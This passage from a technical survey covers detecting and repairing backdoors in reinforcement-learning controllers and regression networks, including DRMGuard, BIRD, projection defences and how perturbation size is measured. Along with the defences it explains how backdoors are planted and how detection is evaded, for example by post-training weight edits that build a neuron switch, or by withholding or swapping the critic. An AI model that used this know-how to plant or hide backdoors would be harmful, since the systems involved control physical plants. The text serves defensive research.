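Consistency also has a trivial solution. If T overwrites every reading with a fixed value, any policy receives the same observation each time and repeats its action exactly. For the tank, overwriting only the level reading has nearly the same effect, because the level mostly determines the valve opening. In the table, the clean policy with the stuck reading has a standard deviation of 0.7, the same as the backdoor that shuts the valve. So the search can succeed on a clean policy by hiding the state from it.

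### Inversion for regression networks

Regression networks, which here estimate continuous quantities from images, pose a similar problem. In *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a detector for them, DRMGuard, around the consistency objective. They tested it on networks that estimate a person's gaze direction or head angle from a photograph. The backdoors forced a fixed output, such as one gaze direction, whenever the trigger was present.

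DRMGuard trains a small generator network G that turns each image x into a changed image x′, so the recovered trigger can differ from one image to the next. It minimises

λ₁ · (average variance of the outputs) + (average size of x′ − x) + λ₂ · r

where size is the sum of absolute pixel changes. The term r comes from the network's last layer. That layer computes each output from a list of internal values, called the feature vector h, and a fixed weight vector w:

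y = w · h + b = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos α + b

Here α is the angle between the two vectors and b is a constant. Du and colleagues found that, in backdoored networks from four attacks on two datasets, the variance of the angle on triggered images was at most about 8% of its variance on clean images. The length of h was less reliable and sometimes varied more with the trigger than without it. They therefore defined r as the ratio of the two angle variances and made the search reduce it.

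A single search produces one candidate, so DRMGuard cannot compare labels as Neural Cleanse does. It flags a network if the average change is less than 3% of the total pixel value of the largest clean image in the sample. On the gaze dataset MPIIFaceGaze, it caught all ten backdoored networks for each of the four attacks and wrongly flagged one of ten clean networks. The attacks included a fixed red square, a slight warping of the whole image, and a trigger that a second network generates separately for each image.

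DRMGuard's performance varied on other datasets. With the warping attack, it classified all 20 networks correctly on one head-pose dataset and missed three of ten backdoors on another. On a second gaze dataset, it missed two backdoors and flagged four of ten clean networks. Each search took about 16 minutes.

Du and colleagues also adapted Neural Cleanse to regression by making the target output a variable in the search. They scored it by how often it ranked a backdoored network as more suspicious than a clean one, where 0.5 is again guesswork:

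| Attack | Adapted Neural Cleanse | DRMGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed square | 0.270 | 1.000 |
| Generated trigger | 0.300 | 1.000 |
| Warping | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| Fixed square, only on images already near the target | 0.005 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.005 means the ranking was almost completely backwards, with clean networks nearly always needing the smaller change. But the adapted method has almost the same objective as DRMGuard's variance term, because leaving the target free amounts to searching for consistent outputs. (It uses absolute rather than squared error, so the best target is the median rather than the mean.) The difference in results therefore probably comes from DRMGuard's other parts.

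Two experiments support this. When Du and colleagues removed r, the search could no longer find a change that made the outputs agree. It shrank the change instead, and all ten clean networks were flagged for having small "triggers". An inspector can avoid this particular error by checking that the outputs agree before looking at the size of the change.

DRMGuard also limits changes to the pixels that most influence the output. Without this limit, it again flagged every clean network, this time because the search had found a natural weakness. The search altered the area around the eyes, which destroyed the information about gaze, much as overwriting the tank's level reading destroys the information about its level. The network then gave nearly the same answer for every face.

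Applying the same limit to a controller could backfire, however. Li, Zhang and colleagues found in *TooBadRL* that backdoors in control policies tend to work better on influential readings, so protecting those readings would steer the search away from the most likely triggers. An attacker can put an image trigger in a corner that the task ignores, but a controller with only three readings may need all of them.

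The term r can be unreliable if a policy's output passes through a function that keeps it within the actuator's limits. The valve can then stay fully open while the value feeding that function varies widely, so the angles need not agree even though the actions do. The 3% threshold does not carry over either, because it is a fraction of total pixel brightness. An inspector would have to set a new threshold from clean policies. False alarms can also be sensitive to the settings. In Du and colleagues' results on the first gaze dataset, lowering λ₂ from 800 to 600 raised the false alarms from one to five out of ten, and raising it to 1,000 eliminated them.

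Little published work uses inputs closer to a controller's. Du and colleagues cite a 2021 defence by Xi Li, George Kesidis and others for regression networks that take only five numbers as input, but note that it considered just one attack, designed in the same paper. Later work has continued to use images. *SecureGaze* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence for gaze estimation in digital and physical settings, and reports that it outperformed seven defences adapted from those for classifiers.

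### Backdoors that still respond to the state

The attacks on regression networks all force a fixed output, which targeted and consistency searches are suited to find. A backdoor can also give the policy a different goal. The triggered robot in Modified Safety Gymnasium drives to the red circle instead of the green one, so it still turns left or right depending on where the circles are. Its actions vary about as much as before, and no single a* describes them.

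The reversed valve in the table is an extreme case. The backdoor produces the same four openings as normal operation in a different order, so their standard deviation and their average distance from a shut valve, or any other fixed target, are unchanged. Neither a targeted nor a consistency search can therefore distinguish this trigger from no change. An untargeted search can detect it, since the valve moves by 40 points on average, but will also return the ordinary reactions described earlier.

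An inspector who can guess the alternative goal has a better option, which is to let the target depend on the state. For the robot, swapping the green and red lidar channels in the observation gives swap(s), and π(swap(s)) is the action the policy would take if the circles had changed places. The search can then minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖π(T(sᵢ)) − π(swap(sᵢ))‖ + λ·size(T)

which looks for a change that makes the robot treat red as green. T must leave the red and green channels alone, or the search will simply learn to swap them. This costs one search for each goal the inspector can think of, and requires a task where they can write the goal into the observation.

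Some triggers defeat all of these objectives. The traffic triggers, for example, set every reading the policy observes, so any policy's action will be consistent. Acceleration is also a normal action in other traffic, so neither the action nor its spread shows that anything is wrong. Acceleration is harmful here only because the car in front is close and slow. Finding such a trigger requires an objective that accounts for consequences. The inspector can measure return in simulation or estimate it with a critic. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence that, according to Guo and Huang, requires a critic.

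| Suspected behaviour when triggered | Objective to use | Likely false candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One action the inspector can guess, such as full acceleration | Targeted | Readings that call for that action in any policy |
| One fixed action, unknown to the inspector | Consistency, then targeted at the average action | Changes that hide the state from the policy |
| Erratic actions | Untargeted | Normal reactions to changed readings |
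| Pursuit of a different goal | Targeted at the actions for that goal if the inspector can guess it, otherwise untargeted | Changes to the readings that show the goal |
| A normal-looking action in the wrong situation | Critic or simulated return | States where any policy would do badly |

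## Measuring the size of a perturbation in sensor units

Most of these searches penalise the size of the change, so the measure of size affects which candidate they return. Raw sensor readings give no natural measure, because their numerical values depend on the units. Suppose two changes both make the self-driving car crash. One shortens the gap reading by 2 metres, and the other raises the leader's speed reading by 3 metres per second. In these units, the gap change is smaller. If the supplier had recorded the gap in millimetres, the gap change would be 2,000 and the speed change would be smaller, even though the car and its policy would be the same.

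### Scaling each reading

The usual remedy is to divide the change in each reading by σⱼ, the standard deviation of that reading in normal operation:

δ̃ⱼ = δⱼ / σⱼ

Dividing each change by the normal variation in that reading cancels the units. If the gap normally varies by 4 metres and the leader's speed by 1 metre per second, a 2-metre change in the gap has a size of 0.5 and a 3-metre-per-second change in speed has a size of 3, whatever units the supplier used. Research on adversarial attacks, which disturb the readings of ordinary policies, also uses normalisation. For simulated robots, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) limits the attack in normalised units. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) normalises the readings in simpler control tasks so that their scales do not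 affect the comparison.

The inspector should calculate σⱼ from their own rollouts, because a supplier who planted a backdoor could also have chosen misleading scales. The rollouts should include start-ups and ordinary disturbances. Data from steady operation alone would make σⱼ too small, so every disturbance would look too large.

A reading that never varies has σⱼ = 0, so any change to it has infinite size. Attackers can use such readings. In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) planted a trigger in a policy that plays the Atari game Boxing from the console's memory. The trigger changes one byte, which is always zero in normal play, to 255. Replacing a zero σⱼ with the sensor's resolution makes the size finite, but this trigger would still look very large.

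### Adding up the changes

A norm combines the scaled changes into one number. L0 counts the readings that changed, L1 adds up the absolute changes, L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, and L∞ is the largest absolute change. For a policy with four readings, they can disagree about which of two changes is smaller:

| Change, in standard deviations | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
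| One reading by 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All four readings by 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

L0 and L1 suit triggers that overwrite one reading, like those in *UNIDOOR* and *TooBadRL*. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) argues that the number of altered inputs matters more in tables than in images, because a table has far fewer inputs. The same applies to most sensor vectors. Gradient descent can't reduce L0 directly because small steps don't change the count, so L1 is the practical substitute. L1's slope stays constant as a change shrinks, which pushes unneeded changes to zero.

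L2 tolerates many moderate changes, and L∞ suits triggers that change every reading slightly. According to *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024), earlier attacks on observations typically used L∞. An inspector who reuses code from those attacks will therefore tend to find small, widespread changes and may overlook a single stuck gauge.

Overwriting a reading with a fixed value also has a minimum size, whereas an offset can be arbitrarily small. If the inserted value lies z standard deviations from the reading's average, the root-mean-square change is √(1 + z²) standard deviations. The minimum is 1, which occurs when the inserted value is the average, because overwriting still removes all the normal variation. It's therefore better to compare overwritten readings with each other than with offsets.

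### Sensors that move together

Scaling treats each reading separately, but many sensors move together. Suppose two thermometers on the same pipe have a correlation of 0.95. Both readings rise by one standard deviation whenever the pipe warms up a little, but it almost never happens that one rises by a standard deviation while the other falls by the same amount. Yet the changes (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) have the same L2 size, 1.41.

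The Mahalanobis distance separates them. For a change δ it is

√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each reading and the covariance of each pair. As Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, point out, it equals the L2 norm if the readings are uncorrelated and have unit variance.

For the two thermometers, the Mahalanobis distances are easiest to calculate from the sum and the difference of the scaled readings. The sum has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.95 = 3.9 and a standard deviation of 1.97. The difference has a variance of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.32. The change (+1, +1) moves the sum by 2 and leaves the difference unchanged, so its Mahalanobis distance is 1.01 standard deviations. The change (+1, −1) moves only the difference, also by 2, so its distance is 6.32 standard deviations.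 If the readings are normally distributed, an observation at (+1, −1) from the average is about 300 million times less likely than one at (+1, +1).

Ordinary norms don't account for how the data are distributed. In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025), a norm-limited attack on the Adult dataset produced samples that visibly depart from the original data. Erdemir and colleagues trained malware detectors to resist perturbations limited either by a uniform norm or by measures based on the data, including Mahalanobis distance. The data-based limits gave better protection against real evasion attacks in every comparison. The attackers had to keep their files working, so they could not alter the features freely.

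An attacker who tampers with one thermometer has no such restriction. Raising that reading alone by one standard deviation gives a Mahalanobis distance of 3.20, so the penalty disfavors the single-sensor triggers that L0 ranks as smallest. The Mahalanobis penalty is a better choice for physical triggers, where the plant itself produces the readings.

For physical triggers, the relevant distance is between the average normal observation and the triggered one, as in the outlier check by Wang, Sarkar and colleagues. *TabAttackBench* (2025) calls an observation an outlier if this distance exceeds the square root of a chi-squared critical value. For two readings at the 99% level, that threshold is 3.03.

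The check weakens as readings are added. With 160 uncorrelated readings, the threshold is about 14.3, and a typical normal observation scores 12.6. Moving one reading by five standard deviations raises that to only about 13.6, so the check would miss a large fault in one sensor. Checking each reading separately as well would catch it.

### Smoothness and physical limits

Trigger searches on images often include a smoothness penalty, which sums the differences between neighbouring entries of the mask. This makes sense for pixels, because neighbouring pixels show neighbouring parts of a scene and a sticker covers a connected patch. It also makes sense for a lidar ring if the last beam counts as a neighbour of the first, but the penalty should be weak there because two blocks on opposite sides of a robot form two separate patches.

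Sensor channels in an arbitrary order have no meaningful neighbours. A mask of (1, 1, 0, 0) has a penalty of 1. If the supplier had listed the second and third channels in the opposite order, the same mask would be (1, 0, 1, 0), with a penalty of 3. When a policy receives several channels over several time steps, the penalty can apply along time but not across channels.

A search can also exclude impossible readings outright. The simplest method is to clip each reading to the sensor's range after every step. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) notes that image data satisfies such limits automatically, whereas an attack on tabular data needs an explicit rule to stop it from returning a negative age. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues required their trigger speeds to lie between zero and free-flow traffic speed, and the distance between front bumpers to be at least the leading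 car's length.

Other limits apply to how readings change over time. A car's speed can't jump by 10 metres per second between readings, and its gap to the leader must change at a rate equal to the leader's speed minus its own. The gap was closing at 0.35 metres per second at the readings that activated the congestion attack, so a candidate that holds all three readings constant would break the second limit.

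Standard attack programs rarely enforce such relations. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) found only one earlier attack on tabular models that supported them. An inspector with a simulator can avoid the problem by searching over the plant's states instead of its sensor readings.

These limits apply to triggers that the plant produces. If an attacker can alter the data on its way to the policy, the only certain limits are the values the data format can represent and any plausibility checks allow. The cart velocity of 100 in *UNIDOOR* would fail any realistic range check, so a search restricted to physical limits would miss that trigger.

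### Width and rarity of a region

The width of a state-region trigger in each reading, (uⱼ − lⱼ)/σⱼ, shows how precisely an attacker would have to steer the plant. Width is more informative than length, which isn't fixed because the car's distance from the crash region depends on the traffic at that moment. A region much narrower than the sensor noise would be hard to use and is more likely to be a quirk of the network.

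The inspector also needs the probability that a normal observation falls in the region, which depends on the region's location as well as its width. For the two thermometers, a square region half a standard deviation wide contains about 6% of normal observations if it is centred at (+1, +1), but about 3 in 100 million if it is centred at (+1, −1).

A policy's normal return limits how often a harmful region can occur. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues' backdoored crash policy earned 1.0 less than the clean policy's 469.2. Even if accidental crashes caused the whole difference, and each one reduced the return to zero, they would have happened in only about 0.2% of rollouts. A backdoor that does less damage each time could be active more often for the same loss of return.

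The inspector can estimate the probability by counting the rollouts that enter the region. If none of 1,000 independent rollouts enters it, the probability per rollout is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Estimating smaller probabilities requires a fitted model, such as kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each sample and adds the curves up. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues used this method for quantities that vary between drivers, such as reaction time. Any such model is least reliable far from the data, where rare regions lie.

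### Directions with little variance

Bharti and colleagues instead assume that triggers lie in directions where clean observations hardly vary. They calculate Σ from clean data and find its eigenvectors, which are uncorrelated directions of variation. The d directions with the most variance form the safe subspace E, and the rest form its complement, E⊥. A trigger may add any change that lies entirely within E⊥. For the thermometers, E is the direction in which both readings move together, and E⊥ is the direction in which they move apart.

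Their defence projects every observation onto E before the policy receives it. For the thermometers, this replaces both scaled readings with their average, which removes the change (+1, −1) completely and leaves (+1, +1) untouched. The defence requires no search and no retraining. If the assumption holds, Bharti and colleagues prove that the loss in expected return is at most

L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

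where D is the number of readings, the λ terms are the variances in the discarded directions, L limits how fast the policy's output can change, and ε shrinks as the defender collects more clean data. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so the guarantee is useful only if the discarded variance is almost zero.

In Boxing, the policy had 32 readings, and the variance dropped sharply after the 24th direction. With no more than 24 clean samples, the defence restored the policy's normal performance while the trigger was present.

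A trigger search could use the same assumption by looking only within E⊥, which for Boxing would mean adjusting eight numbers instead of 32. A Mahalanobis penalty does the opposite. It penalizes changes in E⊥ most heavily, so a search that used it would reject the Boxing trigger as impossibly large. But a search restricted to E⊥ could never find a trigger that resembles normal operation, so an inspector who doesn't know which kind to expect needs to run both searches.

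In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the projection defence depends on the assumption. Their policy controls a mobile phone network and observes eight channels, including bitrate, error rate and signal strength, over 20 time steps. They standardised every reading first, which matters because the directions of greatest variance also depend on the units.

Uddin and colleagues planted backdoors with four attack methods. When they removed the part of each trigger that lay in E, the defence recovered all of the lost return, but that set-up almost guarantees success. They then used the unmodified triggers, which lower the bitrate and raise the error rate much as a poor connection would:

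| Attack | Share of the trigger's length in E⊥ | Lost return recovered |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% |

Uddin and colleagues conclude that this share is the only predictor of recovery. Four attacks on one dataset are weak evidence for that, but the geometry explains the pattern, because projection keeps whatever lies in E.

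Their detector, which measures how far an observation extends into E⊥, also did little better than guessing on the last three attacks. A small classifier that used ratios between channels and checks of physical consistency identified triggered observations perfectly, but it needed triggered examples for training, which an inspector doesn't have. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, was trained only on clean data and recovered at least 94% of the lost return for every attack. Unlike a projection, it can represent curved relations between readings, so its reconstruction error might measure a perturbation's size better than Mahalanobis distance does.

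### The missing tile

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, showed the projection defence failing on Breakout, where Bharti and colleagues had shown it working. The earlier trigger was a square in a corner of the screen, while Vyas and colleagues used a missing tile in the wall that the player knocks down. Tiles often disappear in normal play, so those pixels vary a lot and a missing tile lies largely within E.

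The projection left the gap visible, and the policy's performance did not recover, even with 32,768 clean samples. Changing the dimension of the safe subspace made little difference. The calculation also took several days, longer than it took to train the policy.

Vyas and colleagues call their trigger in-distribution because a missing tile could plausibly appear on the screen. But they also say that the game's mechanics make this gap practically impossible, so it may lie outside Ashcraft and Karra's set Ω of possible observations. An impossible observation can still fit the covariance of normal data, so a hard constraint based on the game's rules could exclude this gap where a variance-based measure would accept it.

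Vyas and colleagues then looked at activations, the outputs of the network's internal neurons. In a grid puzzle where the trigger was a cross of lava squares, a detector calibrated on 10,000 clean episodes caught 92% of triggered episodes and raised false alarms in 3% of clean ones. The detector only works while a trigger is present, but a search for triggers could measure a candidate's size by its effect on the activations. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* does something similar for image triggers that change every pixel and so have no small mask. It constrains the search within the network's internal features, assuming that the trigger's features are orthogonal to the others.

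### When small size is evidence

Small changes to sensor readings can also harm clean control policies. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), an attacker could change each reading of a simulated four-legged robot by at most 0.15. This reduced an ordinary policy's average return from 5,687 to −872, while random noise within the same limit reduced it only to 5,261. But the attacker chose a new perturbation at every step, whereas a trigger search looks for one rule that works throughout. Such a rule is much harder to find in a clean policy.

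A small perturbation is therefore good evidence of a backdoor when the same fixed change works from many different states and clean policies for the same task need a much larger change, measured with the same norm and scales. This comparison suits false readings, such as offsets and overwritten values. It does not help with the unused byte in Boxing, where the trigger is large by any scaled measure. That policy is suspicious because it responds to the byte at all.

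Rarity is the better measure for triggers that the plant produces, because there is no false reading to measure and the attacker needs a trigger that seldom occurs by itself. Bad behavior in a rare state is weak evidence of a backdoor, since clean policies also do badly in states that were rare in training. The inspector can get better evidence by comparing situations that are equally rare and equally dangerous. If the car brakes correctly in most of them but accelerates in one, lack of training is unlikely to explain the acceleration.

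## Searching with the critic

An inspector can also search for the trigger with the critic, the network that predicts return during training. The critic learns from the same poisoned rewards as the policy, so it may predict an unusually high return whenever the trigger is present. BIRD, the defence by Chen and colleagues, therefore looks for a small change to the observation that raises this prediction. It then runs the policy with the change and checks whether the real return falls.

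### What a poisoned reward teaches the critic

Suppose the tank controller normally earns a return of about 100, and an attacker adds a bonus of 50 whenever it shuts the valve with the trigger present. During training, the critic therefore learns to predict a return of about 100 for normal observations and about 150 for triggered ones. In real operation there is no bonus and shutting the valve makes the tank overflow, but the critic still predicts about 150 for triggered observations.

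Chen and colleagues assume that the inspector has the policy, its critic and a clean simulator, but not the poisoned reward function. They use the critic in its place. An action-value critic Q(s, a) predicts the return if the policy takes action a now and behaves as usual afterwards. For a fixed change Δ, BIRD maximises

E[Q(s + Δ, π(s + Δ))] − λ₁‖Δ‖₁ − λ₂·R(Δ)

where E is the average over states that the policy visits in normal operation. R(Δ) is a smoothness penalty, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring entries. Chen and colleagues included it because the known attacks that alter observations all used dense patches. For a vector of unrelated sensors, the inspector should set λ₂ to zero.

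### Sampling changes instead of following the gradient

BIRD doesn't adjust Δ directly. Each entry of the observation lies between 0 and 1, so a change lies between −1 and 1. For entry j, the program draws a number pⱼ from a Beta distribution, which covers exactly the range from 0 to 1, and converts it into a change:

pⱼ ~ Beta(α, α + eⱼ), Δⱼ = 2pⱼ − 1

The constant α is fixed, and the search adjusts eⱼ. The average change is −eⱼ/(2α + eⱼ). With α = 1, an eⱼ of 0 gives an average of 0, an eⱼ of 2 gives −0.5, and an eⱼ of −2/3 gives +0.5. BIRD returns these averages as the candidate trigger. Chen and colleagues use sampling because it gives cleaner results than optimizing each entry separately.

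BIRD improves the distribution with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. It samples changes, scores each with the critic and the penalties, and makes high-scoring changes more likely. REINFORCE uses only the critic's output, so no gradient passes through the critic.

With that gradient, the search could easily find an adversarial example for the critic, a pattern that exploits flaws in the network to raise the prediction without affecting the policy's action. Sampling makes such patterns harder to find but doesn't rule them out, because the critic still receives s + Δ and any sampled change that wrongly raises its prediction scores well. A change that doesn't alter the policy's behaviour will fail the test of real return, but by then the search may have missed the trigger. The risk is greater with a state-value critic V(s), which takes only the observation as input, because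 its prediction doesn't depend on the chosen action.

BIRD can also use a small network to compute eⱼ for each state, so the change varies over time. Chen and colleagues added this to handle triggers that move or change shape. In a controller, it could cause false alarms. Suppose a tank's set point is 50%. The network could subtract 40 points when the level is 90% and add 20 when it is 30%, holding the reading at 50%. A clean critic would then predict a high return because the level appears to be at its set point. A clean policy would leave the valve at its usual setting, and the tank would overflow or run dry.

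Chen and colleagues expect a change found with a clean critic to help the policy choose better actions or have little effect. This holds only if the critic's prediction rises because the action improves, but here it rises because the state looks better. A small patch can rarely make a losing game look like a winning one, but a single level reading describes most of the tank's condition. A fixed Δ is less prone to this error because an offset that makes a high level look normal also makes a normal level look low.

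### The return test and its threshold

BIRD scores a candidate by

φ = (average return with Δ − average return without Δ) / η_max

where η_max is the largest difference in reward that the environment allows. It flags the policy if φ is −0.9 or lower. Chen and colleagues chose this strict threshold to avoid false alarms, since they assume the inspector has no clean policies for calibration.

Their tests include You-Shall-Not-Pass, a two-player game in which the backdoored policies won 52.8% of games without the trigger. If η_max is the full range of win rates, from 0 to 100%, φ cannot fall below −0.528 even if the policy loses every game with the trigger, so BIRD could never flag the policy. Scoring wins as +1 and losses as −1 gives the same result, because it doubles both the change and the range.

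Dividing by the policy's own normal result is more lenient. The last column of the table gives this ratio for the planted triggers in all nine of Chen and colleagues' attack scenarios. The first four rows show Atari scores and the others show win rates.

| Scenario | Without trigger | With planted trigger | Change divided by normal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 8 | −0.97 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 19 | −0.97 |
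| Qbert | 13,488 | 150 | −0.99 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 | 146 | −0.92 |
| StarCraft team, QMIX training | 74.4% | 6.5% | −0.91 |
| StarCraft team, COMA training | 93.0% | 1.3% | −0.99 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 52.8% | 16.5% | −0.69 |
| Sumo-Humans | 28.9% | 11.2% | −0.61 |
| Run-To-Goal-Ants | 49.7% | 22.5% | −0.55 |

With this divisor, the planted triggers in the last three games still miss the threshold. A recovered change could do more damage, because BIRD applies it at every step, while the planted trigger is a short sequence of moves at the start of the game. But even if the You-Shall-Not-Pass policy lost every game, φ would reach −0.9 only with a divisor of 58.7 percentage points or less.

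Chen and colleagues report successful detections in this game, so they must have used a narrow divisor, a looser threshold or a reward that doesn't follow the win rate. They describe the −0.9 threshold as suitable for near-optimal policies and recommend a more conservative one otherwise. For a controller with no natural range of returns, the inspector should set both the divisor and the threshold before running the test, because together they can change the verdict.

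### Detection results

For each scenario, Chen and colleagues trained five backdoored and five clean policies. The Atari backdoors came from TrojDRL, the StarCraft ones from Marnet (an attack on cooperating teams), and those in the last three games from BACKDOORL. Those three games pit simulated humanoids or four-legged robots against each other in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They are BIRD's closest tests to continuous control, although the trigger is an opponent's behaviour instead of a faulty sensor.

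BIRD clearly outperformed Neural Cleanse and Pixel, a later trigger search for classifiers, in all six scenarios where those two methods could run. Those two methods treat each action as a label, so they don't apply to the MuJoCo games. But the main Atari comparison used untargeted backdoors, which Neural Cleanse was already known to miss. These backdoors also suit BIRD, because the attacker rewards every action taken while the trigger is present, which should lead the critic to predict a higher return there.

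Chen and colleagues also tested whether φ works better than the size of the recovered change. They reused the same candidates but flagged a policy if its change altered few entries. They measured both methods by the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection and falls with each missed backdoor and false alarm:

| Scenario | F1 using return | F1 using size |
|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 0.909 | 0.571 |
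| StarCraft team, COMA training | 1.000 | 0.347 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 0.667 | 0.263 |

With ten policies, the Qbert score means that BIRD found all five backdoors and raised one false alarm. The You-Shall-Not-Pass score, the most relevant result for a continuous controller, is no better than flagging all ten policies without running any test, which also gives an F1 of 0.667. BIRD could have scored 0.667 by finding five backdoors with five false alarms, four with three, or three with one.

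The scores for size are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues say they tuned the size threshold and report the best result. Yet a high enough threshold flags all ten policies and scores 0.667, so the best F1 should not be lower than that. All three reported scores are lower, and no set of verdicts on five backdoored and five clean policies gives 0.347 or 0.263. Chen and colleagues may have tuned the threshold for another measure or averaged several runs. Either way, the table doesn't show how much worse size would do at its best threshold.

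In Space Invaders, Chen and colleagues varied the trigger's shape, size and frequency in training. F1 stayed between 0.833 and 1. If each score comes from one run, 0.833 means BIRD caught all five backdoors and raised two false alarms. The same five clean policies had passed the default test, where F1 was 1, so BIRD's classification of a clean policy can apparently change from run to run. An inspector should therefore repeat the search with different random seeds. Five clean policies are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. Even if all five pass, the true rate could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence.

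Chen and colleagues also tried to plant a trigger whose shape and location varied between states. The attack largely failed. The untargeted version lowered the average score only from 580 to 510, and the targeted version lowered it to 445. BIRD's state-dependent search therefore remains mostly untested against the kind of trigger it was meant to find.

### Removing the backdoor

BIRD tries to repair any policy it flags. The obvious repair is to retrain the policy using the true reward function, with the recovered trigger present. Chen and colleagues found that this often made the policy ignore the recovered trigger but still respond to the planted one.

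However, the two triggers activated many of the same neurons. BIRD therefore applies the recovered trigger, finds the 10 to 30 most active neurons and sets their weights to zero. It then retrains the whole policy with the trigger sometimes present. To preserve normal performance, it limits how far the action probabilities on clean observations move from the original policy's, as measured by KL divergence.

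On Qbert, the average score with the planted trigger present rose from 150 to 12,694, while the normal score barely changed, at 13,389. Ordinary retraining without a trigger reached only 173. The projection defence by Bharti and colleagues reached 6,180 but reduced the normal score to 4,941. Resetting the neurons was essential in some cases. For the team trained with COMA, the win rate with the trigger present was 90.7% after the full repair, but 6.7% when Chen and colleagues retrained without resetting them.

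An attacker could try to protect the backdoor by spreading it over many weakly active neurons. Chen and colleagues simulated this by penalising large weights during backdoor training. The repair still raised the Space Invaders score under the trigger from 170 to 512, compared with a normal score of 582.

The repair also lowered the normal win rate in You-Shall-Not-Pass from 52.8% to 48.2%. The inspector would therefore have to repeat a controller's acceptance tests after repairing it.

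### When the critic does not mark the trigger

To teach a policy an action, an attacker only has to make that action more rewarding than the alternatives in the same state. In the tank example, the attacker could replace the bonus of 50 for shutting the valve with a penalty of 50 for doing anything else. The policy would learn the same backdoor and then avoid the penalty, so the critic would predict the ordinary return of 100 and the trigger would not stand out. BIRD's premise can therefore fail even when the attacker poisons the reward.

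The table extends the tank example to other attacks. The predictions are invented, but follow from what the critic would experience in training.

| How the backdoor got in | Predicted return with trigger | Would BIRD's search favour the trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for the backdoor action | 150 | Yes |
| Penalty for every other action | 100 | No |
| Another agent makes the backdoor action pay off | Above 100 | Probably |
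| Simulator punishes every other action | About 100 | No |
| Attacker edits the policy after training | No learned value | Only by chance |
| Bonus, but supplier provides a clean critic | No learned value | Only by chance |

Newer reward-poisoning attacks may weaken the signal. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, criticise earlier attacks for producing values far outside the environment's natural range. Those attacks fail when the reward is properly limited. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack that sets the poisoned rewards so that value functions stay consistent within a set tolerance, and reports almost 100% attack success in 12 Atari games. If that consistency holds in triggered states, the critic's prediction there would hardly differ from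 normal.

An attack can affect the critic's value estimates without changing the reward function. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the attacker supplies a pre-trained agent that makes only legitimate moves. During training, this agent acts so that certain responses to its trigger moves earn the victim more reward. The victim's critic would learn from these genuine rewards that giving those responses after the trigger leads to a higher return, so BIRD's search could probably find the trigger.

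### A missing or substituted critic

The easiest way for a supplier to defeat BIRD is to withhold the critic. The inspector could train a new one by running the policy in a trusted simulator and fitting a network to the returns. But this critic would be trained on the real reward, in episodes that almost never contain the trigger, so nothing in its training would lead it to predict a high return when the trigger appears.

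A supplier could also attach a critic trained with a clean policy. The inspector cannot detect the substitution by comparing the critic's predictions with actual returns in normal rollouts, because a poisoned critic is also accurate there. Chen and colleagues recognise both problems and discuss in their supplement how BIRD might be extended to handle them.

Other methods avoid the supplier's critic. *PolicyCleanse* (2023), a defence for two-player games, searches for an opponent's trigger moves using the reversed reward, so moves score well if the inspected policy does badly. The search requires no assumption about how the attacker trained the backdoor, but it will also find ordinary tactics that beat a clean policy.

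### Backdoors added after training

In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) describe InfrectroRL, an attack that needs no training. It edits some of the weights of a finished policy, which takes minutes on a graphics processor. An attacker could download a public policy, edit it and upload it under a similar name.

The attack turns one neuron in the first layer into a switch. The neuron computes

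q = max(0, Σₙ wₙsₙ + b)

The attacker sets the switch neuron's weights to zero for every reading outside the trigger. For each trigger reading, they choose the upper limit of its range if the weight is positive and the lower limit if it is negative. They then set b so that q is slightly positive when every trigger reading is at its chosen limit. For example, if the trigger uses one reading scaled from 0 to 1, with a weight of 10, and q is 0.1 at the limit, the switch turns on only when the reading is above 0.99. One neuron in each later layer amplifies the signal, and the output layer suppresses every action except the attacker's.

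Across six Atari games, the edited policies took the target action in at least 99% of triggered steps. Their normal performance was between 85% and 100% of the original policy's.

The critic's training did not include this backdoor, so there is no reason to expect its predicted return to be higher when the trigger is present. In some implementations, the policy and critic share their first layers, so the edit could also change the critic's output, but would not necessarily increase it.

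Vyas and colleagues applied BIRD to these policies and to ordinary TrojDRL backdoors. The table gives the average return afterwards:

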